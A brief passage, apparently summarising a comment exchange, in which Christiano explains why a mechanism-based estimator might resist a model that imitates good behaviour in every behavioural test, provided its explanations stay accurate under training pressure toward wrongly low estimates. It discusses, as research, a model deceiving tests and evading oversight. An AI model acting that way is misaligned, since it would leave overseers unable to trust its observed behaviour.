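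Another commenter asked why a model wouldn't learn to fool the estimator, as it might learn to fool behavioural tests. Christiano answered that a model can imitate good behaviour in every test, but an estimate based on its mechanisms can also penalize what it would do elsewhere. For this to work, the explanations have to remain accurate while training pushes the model towards weights with low estimates, including weights whose estimates are wrong.
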